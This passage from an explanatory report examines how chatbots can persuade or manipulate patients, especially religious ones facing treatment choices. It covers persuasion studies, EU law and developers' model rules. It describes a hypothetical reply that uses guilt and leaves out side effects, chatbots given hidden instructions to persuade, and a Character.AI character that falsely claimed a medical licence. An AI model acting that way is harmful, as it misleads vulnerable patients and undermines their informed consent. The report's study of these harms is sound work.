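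A chatbot could therefore steer the woman deciding about chemotherapy more effectively with a long list of medical points than with a verse of Scripture. If it gave her ten true reasons to accept the drugs and two to refuse them, a test for religious or emotional language would not detect the imbalance. The imbalance could still be unfair to her, especially if she believed the chatbot had told her everything relevant.

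### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Chatbots can be persuasive even though personal information has only a small effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several groups of people in 18,978 typed conversations. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers offered cash prizes to the most persuasive, and the debaters chose the issues and were paid to research them.

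In the experiments with debaters, the models moved opinion by about 14 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat. The debaters moved it by 8.3 points and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. In a separate experiment, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the models moved it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. No individual debater or member of the public was clearly more persuasive than the models.

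The researchers told the models to provide information, not to exploit anyone's personality, and the models' main advantage was how much information they could write. A typical reply from a model was 294 words long and began almost immediately, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

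Giving people many claims is risky if they cannot judge how accurate those claims are. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false. A patient who receives dozens of medical claims in a quarter of an hour is unlikely to judge them much better.

The models also persuaded people to donate money. People who talked to a model about Save the Children gave the charity 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had an unrelated chat. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased donations by less than 7 pence. Donating is a real choice rather than an opinion, but this choice was small and made with the researchers' money a few minutes after the conversation.

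When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. But this fading offers little protection to someone making a medical decision. A patient may have to accept or refuse chemotherapy within weeks, and the treatment may be over or no longer useful by the time a chatbot's influence wears off.

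The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues seems to contradict these results. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people (standardised difference 0.02, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But it only included studies found up to May 2025, and most of the comparisons used models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families. In seven of the 12, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation, which removes much of the advantage a model gets from answering objections at length. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive current chatbots are.

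The meta-analysis doesn't help settle the dispute about personalisation either, because only one of its seven experiments, the one by Salvi and colleagues, used it. Hölbling and colleagues list personalisation as a gap for future research.

### A label is not a belief

One reason for the small effects is that demographic details and personality scores are only clues to which argument will work. A simple model shows how much depends on the quality of the clue. Suppose half of all users respond better to message A and half to message B, and the better message moves each person *d* points further than the other. A chatbot that picks a message at random gets the average of the two effects. If personal information lets it pick the better message with probability *p*, then:

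Gain from personal information = (*p* − 0.5) × *d*

The table applies this to invented figures.

| How often the chatbot picks the better message | Gain if the messages differ by 2 points | Gain if they differ by 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 9 |

In the first row, personalisation is wrong more often than right, so the chatbot is less persuasive than if it guessed. The other rows show that a weak clue adds little even when the choice of message matters a lot. Solomon and colleagues' survey about mRNA vaccines suggested that a religious label is often a weak clue. The heart rates and pupil sizes in the hidden sensor experiment were even weaker clues to people's reasons.

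A belief the user has just stated is a much better clue than a demographic profile. The age, sex and denomination of the woman considering chemotherapy would not reveal what she believes about her body, and a chatbot can use what she has told it without a profile. The "non-personalised" chatbots in these experiments could respond to whatever people typed. The trials therefore measured what stored information added to an ordinary conversation, not what a chatbot gains by responding to the user.

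Knowing more about users does little to make a chatbot more persuasive if people respond to much the same arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their political chatbots each person's opinion and the reasons for it, in the person's own words, and the gain was still below 1 point. Either the models used those reasons badly or, as the researchers suggest, people differ less than expected in which arguments persuade them. For most political questions, the left-hand column of gains is probably the relevant one.

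Some religious beliefs could make a much larger difference in medical decisions. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may reject an operation that involves a transfusion. An argument about survival rates might barely move her, but learning that a hospital offers the surgery without transfusion could change her decision. None of the experiments tested a choice like this, so their small average effects cannot rule out a large effect for such a patient.

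In her case, a large effect would not by itself indicate manipulation. If the hospital does offer the operation, the chatbot has told her about an option that fits her belief. But if the chatbot presents a treatment as compatible with her faith without checking whether it involves blood products, its knowledge of her faith could lead her to accept a treatment she would otherwise have refused. A trial that recorded only whether she agreed to surgery would count both outcomes as successful persuasion.

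## European law and developers' rules on manipulative health chatbots

A chatbot for people recovering from a stroke can answer their questions, track their recovery and encourage them to take their tablets. In the European Union, each function can create different legal duties. In *Reaching the last mile*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) examined those duties, drawing on their experience of developing such a chatbot in the Czech Republic. Two researchers in human-computer interaction made the first assessment, and four legal scholars corrected it over three rounds until everyone agreed. The result is informed opinion about how regulators would probably read the rules.

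### How EU law classifies a stroke chatbot

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. For example, a wooden stick is a medical device if its manufacturer sells it for holding down a patient's tongue, but not if it is sold for ice lollies. Devices fall into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Makers can certify most Class I software themselves, but from Class IIa upwards they need clinical evidence and an outside review.

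| Function | Version with light rules | Version with strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Explains what aphasia is | Tells a patient whether she can drink wine with her stroke medication |
| Monitoring recovery | Collects questionnaires for a research registry | Suggests a diagnosis or treatment from the answers |
| Motivating patients | Sends everyone the same tip about staying active | Tailors its prompts to the patient's condition and treatment |

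The light versions usually fall outside the regulation if the chatbot is for the general public. A hospital that gives the same chatbot to stroke patients at discharge should assume that the regulation applies, though a function that explains aphasia might still be only Class I. The riskiest function normally determines the class of the whole product.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds only one duty for developers of most chatbots, which is to tell users that they are talking to an AI. A chatbot in Class IIa or above automatically counts as high-risk, so its developer must also manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. A purely scripted chatbot with no machine learning does not count as AI under the Act, even if its script exploits users' guilt.

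How a chatbot frames its medical purpose can change how the law treats it. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of suggesting a daily walk, which is wellness advice for the general public but may count as treatment if the chatbot offers it to stroke survivors to help them regain movement. Tone and personality generally make no difference unless they signal medical authority, so adding Scripture to a treatment recommendation would probably not change the chatbot's classification. General chatbots such as ChatGPT typically fall outside the Medical Device Regulation because their makers do not intend them for medical use and warn people against relying on them for health advice.

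### When encouragement becomes manipulation

Motivational features also raise a legal question, because the AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Marsfeldt and colleagues distinguish acceptable nudges from manipulation. The nudge "You set a goal of walking daily, want to go now?" supports an aim the patient chose, while "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family" exploits guilt. Reply C put much the same pressure on the woman considering chemotherapy with its statement that her family would be watching.

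They present their manipulative examples as grounds for exclusion under the Act, which overstates the law. One example is "You should do your exercises now", which they fault for giving no explanation. A curt reminder to do physiotherapy is unlikely to cause the significant harm that the ban requires. The examples are more useful for designing considerate chatbots than for judging what is illegal.

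Under Recital 29, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, the bans should not affect medical practices such as physical rehabilitation if these follow medical standards and the applicable law. A chatbot that encourages stroke patients to do their agreed exercises fits this description well, but a general chatbot that pressures a stranger to accept chemotherapy does not.

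### The two bans, element by element

The bans in Article 5 of the Act have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulative techniques and Article 5(1)(b) with exploiting vulnerable people. Each ban applies only if all its elements are present. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

#### Technique

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only to techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Recital 29 includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. The law could therefore cover an open guilt trip, which definitions that treat all manipulation as hidden would exclude.

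#### Distortion of behaviour

Both bans apply only if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret them. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes lawful persuasion as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. A health agency's leaflet would normally qualify as lawful persuasion, but a chatbot with secret instructions to persuade might not, even if its claims were true.

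#### Impaired informed decision

Under Article 5(1)(a), the technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. A misleading answer therefore does not meet this test if the patient would have made the same choice without it.

#### Significant harm

The practice must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and it may fall on someone else.

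Commentators differ over whether anyone must intend that harm. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend it, which could permit manipulation meant to benefit the user. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "or the effect", and under recital 29 an intention to cause significant harm is unnecessary. The guidelines are also non-binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Whether intent is required matters because training can produce manipulation that nobody planned, as it did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

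#### Exploited vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The system does not have to deceive people or impair their ability to make an informed decision.

Religion is not on that list, but recital 29 names "ethnic or religious minorities" among the people whose situation may make them easier to exploit. This protects people because of their social position rather than their devotion. A Jehovah's Witness could qualify almost anywhere in the EU, while a Catholic in Poland probably could not, even if a chatbot exploited her faith in the same way.

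Illness is not on the list either. EU law defines disability in terms of long-term impairments that may hinder a person's participation in society. The lasting effects of a stroke would often qualify. The fear that follows a cancer diagnosis would be harder to fit within that definition, although it may leave a patient more open to pressure than many disabilities do.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have delayed the rules for high-risk systems without changing the wording of these two bans.

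### Applying the bans to Reply C

Suppose that the woman accepted chemotherapy after reading Reply C, and a regulator investigated the company behind the chatbot.

| Element | Evidence in Reply C | Difficulty of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Guilt, urgency and missing side effects | Easy to see in the text, but "purposefully" is disputable |
| Impaired informed decision | She did not learn about infection or numbness | Fairly easy, unless her oncologist had already told her |
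| A decision she would not otherwise have made | She had been inclined to refuse | Hard, because her doctor and family may also have influenced her |
| Significant harm | Possible infection or lasting numbness | Hard, because the treatment also improves survival |
| Exploited vulnerability, for Article 5(1)(b) | Her faith, fear and cancer | Hard, unless she belongs to a minority or has a disability |

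Showing harm may be the biggest obstacle. In this invented case, the treatment can have serious side effects, but it also keeps 10 more patients in every 100 alive after ten years, so the company could argue that its chatbot probably did the patient good.

Suppose the chatbot used the same guilt and Scripture to make her refuse treatment, and left out the survival figures instead. A regulator could show likely harm much more easily, because ten more in 100 patients like her would die within ten years if they refused. The pressure on her judgement would be the same in both cases. Article 5 therefore gives little protection to someone a chatbot manipulates into a treatment that most doctors would recommend. The same difficulty arises in the HPV trial, where Sehgal's chatbots had hidden instructions to persuade parents, because the vaccine was likely to benefit their children.

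The bans also concern AI systems, so a company could dismiss one bad reply as a fluke. A regulator would have a stronger case if it asked the chatbot the same question many times, with and without mentioning the woman's faith, and found that the replies regularly used guilt and left out information when her faith was mentioned. These tests would show how the system behaves, but not what any particular patient would have decided without it.

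### Religious and health data

Data protection law applies earlier, when the chatbot receives information about the user. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data about health and data that reveals religious beliefs. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that this protection covers information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. A chatbot that inferred a user's religion from her questions about fasting could therefore be handling sensitive data even if she never named her faith.

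Companies need a specific legal ground to use such data. For a commercial health chatbot, Marsfeldt and colleagues consider explicit consent the most appropriate ground and often the only reliable one. They also say that even receiving or storing what a user volunteers counts as processing it. A company can hardly claim that it didn't expect to receive such data, since people predictably disclose it when they can type freely.

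Consent must be for a specific purpose. A Muslim patient might consent to a chatbot remembering her religion so that it can warn her about gelatine in capsules. That would not allow the company to use her religion to choose the most persuasive argument for an operation. She could also withdraw her consent later.

Inside Privacy reports that the Commission's guidelines treat GDPR compliance as a way to reduce the risk of manipulation. Compliance would restrict secret profiling, such as the use of bodily signals in the hidden sensor experiment. It does less about a chatbot that uses only what a patient has just typed, with her agreement, and then answers her unfairly. The GDPR's general requirement to process data fairly might help there, but it doesn't specify which appeals to religion are fair.

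Under medical-device law, a chatbot that uses a patient's health data to tailor advice can count as a medical device. Using her religion to choose which reasons to give her would not normally make it one, although this could affect her decision just as much.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

Developers' own rules cover some of the conduct that the law misses. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these values is specifically about religion, but several of the new rules are relevant to it.

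A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers memories and other context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, quotes the rule that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and avoid treating a one-off request as a lasting preference. If a user asks how it used her personal information, it should answer fully and accurately.

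Objectivity is another default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume she wants one based on its guess about what she would like to hear. A Catholic can therefore ask for a Catholic answer, but should not get one just for mentioning Mass. Models that followed this rule would avoid the pattern in JaleesBench, where telling models that the user was a practising Muslim greatly increased quotations from Islamic texts.

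The rules on human agency are harder to apply when the patient is religious. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the changes, quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The same passage allows the model to point out that a harder choice may better serve the user's "deeper commitments", as long as it leaves the decision to her. Reply B would be a reasonable attempt to do this. But the model would still have to choose which commitment to mention and how to describe it, and those choices could steer the woman even if it never told her what to do.

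Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. This is a serious gap for religious patients. A model clearly should not invent a commandment, but it is much harder to decide how often it should return to a belief the patient mentioned once.

He also reports that the Spec's absolute limits are unchanged. In an earlier version, reproduced on the Chinese developer site CSDN, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. An OpenAI employee quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* says another earlier addition tells models to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on them. A model following that addition might suggest that a frightened patient talk to her family or pastor, and should not plead with her to stay in the chat, as some companion apps do.

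OpenAI has also changed its guidance on warmth. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October 2026 version drops most detailed guidance on style and lets the style follow users' preferences. That may suit people better, but a preference for a gentle tone should not affect the medical facts a chatbot gives, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that it can.

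### What Anthropic wants from Claude

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, addresses many of the same issues differently. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

The constitution is more explicit about emotional appeals. It says Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only when this is "accurate and relevant", and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. This resembles the test drawn from Noggle's account. It would rule out Reply C's one-sided alarm, but it has the same difficulty with guilt. The constitution also treats discomfort about disclosing an influence as a warning sign. For Reply B, a developer could ask whether it would be willing to tell the woman why one of the two readings came first.

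When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while caring that the person has other sources of support. Anthropic's standard of honesty rules out even white lies, so a chatbot that followed it could not falsely reassure a patient or claim to share their faith. In an example about honesty, Anthropic says Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it. Claude could therefore explain why Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood, but the example is less helpful when a Witness asks whether her own faith permits a particular blood product.

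### Do the models follow these rules?

According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company reported early tests in which its models followed the rules better than its best system from May 2024 but still had considerable room for improvement. OpenAI ran these tests itself, long before it added the new rules on memory, and they did not focus on religious or medical decisions.

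PersistBench gives indirect evidence, because it found the deference to stored beliefs that OpenAI's new rule on context is meant to prevent. But its tests used deliberately difficult cases and predate the rule.

KIberblick suggests checking compliance by asking a model why it personalised an answer. This check is easy but unreliable, as Gemini's reports about its own advice in Basu's experiment showed. Repeating the question without the personal detail would be a better test.

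### A chatbot that claimed a medical licence

Regulators have an easier task when a chatbot makes a false claim they can look up. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over a character called Emilie. The character's profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" (Michigan Public, 2026). A user had created the character, which had about 45,500 interactions by mid-April.

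The state alleges that when an investigator told Emilie about feeling sad, tired and unmotivated, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. According to Troutman (2026), a law firm's account of the complaint, the chatbot also claimed to have trained at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and held licences in Britain and Pennsylvania. It gave a Pennsylvania licence number that the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim* describes as invalid.

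Pennsylvania argues that the company is practising medicine without authorisation, in breach of the state's Medical Practice Act, and wants a court to order it to stop. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) calls the case the state's first lawsuit against a chatbot's owner over medical content. These are allegations. The court may have to decide how far a company is responsible for a character that a user designed.

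Other health chatbots have used titles like Emilie's. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots available in September 2024. The names or descriptions of 59% presented them as medical experts, with titles such as "Doctor" or "Therapist". None had approval from the European, American or Australian regulators.

A state can check a claimed medical licence number against licensing records, and a false claim to hold a licence is false whichever user reads it. One transcript can therefore provide strong evidence. Pennsylvania's case rests on the unauthorised practice of medicine, so the state does not have to show that Emilie changed anyone's treatment or exploited a particular weakness, whereas a regulator using Article 5 would.

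Reply C contains no false credential, and its only statistic is correct. To show that the chatbot tailored its pressure to the woman's faith, an investigator would need to see how it answered similar patients with different beliefs. Even a chatbot that falsely claimed to be a fellow Christian would be harder to pursue than Emilie, because Christians don't need a licence. If Character.AI removed every false medical title from its platform, its characters could still use a patient's religion or family to push her towards a treatment.
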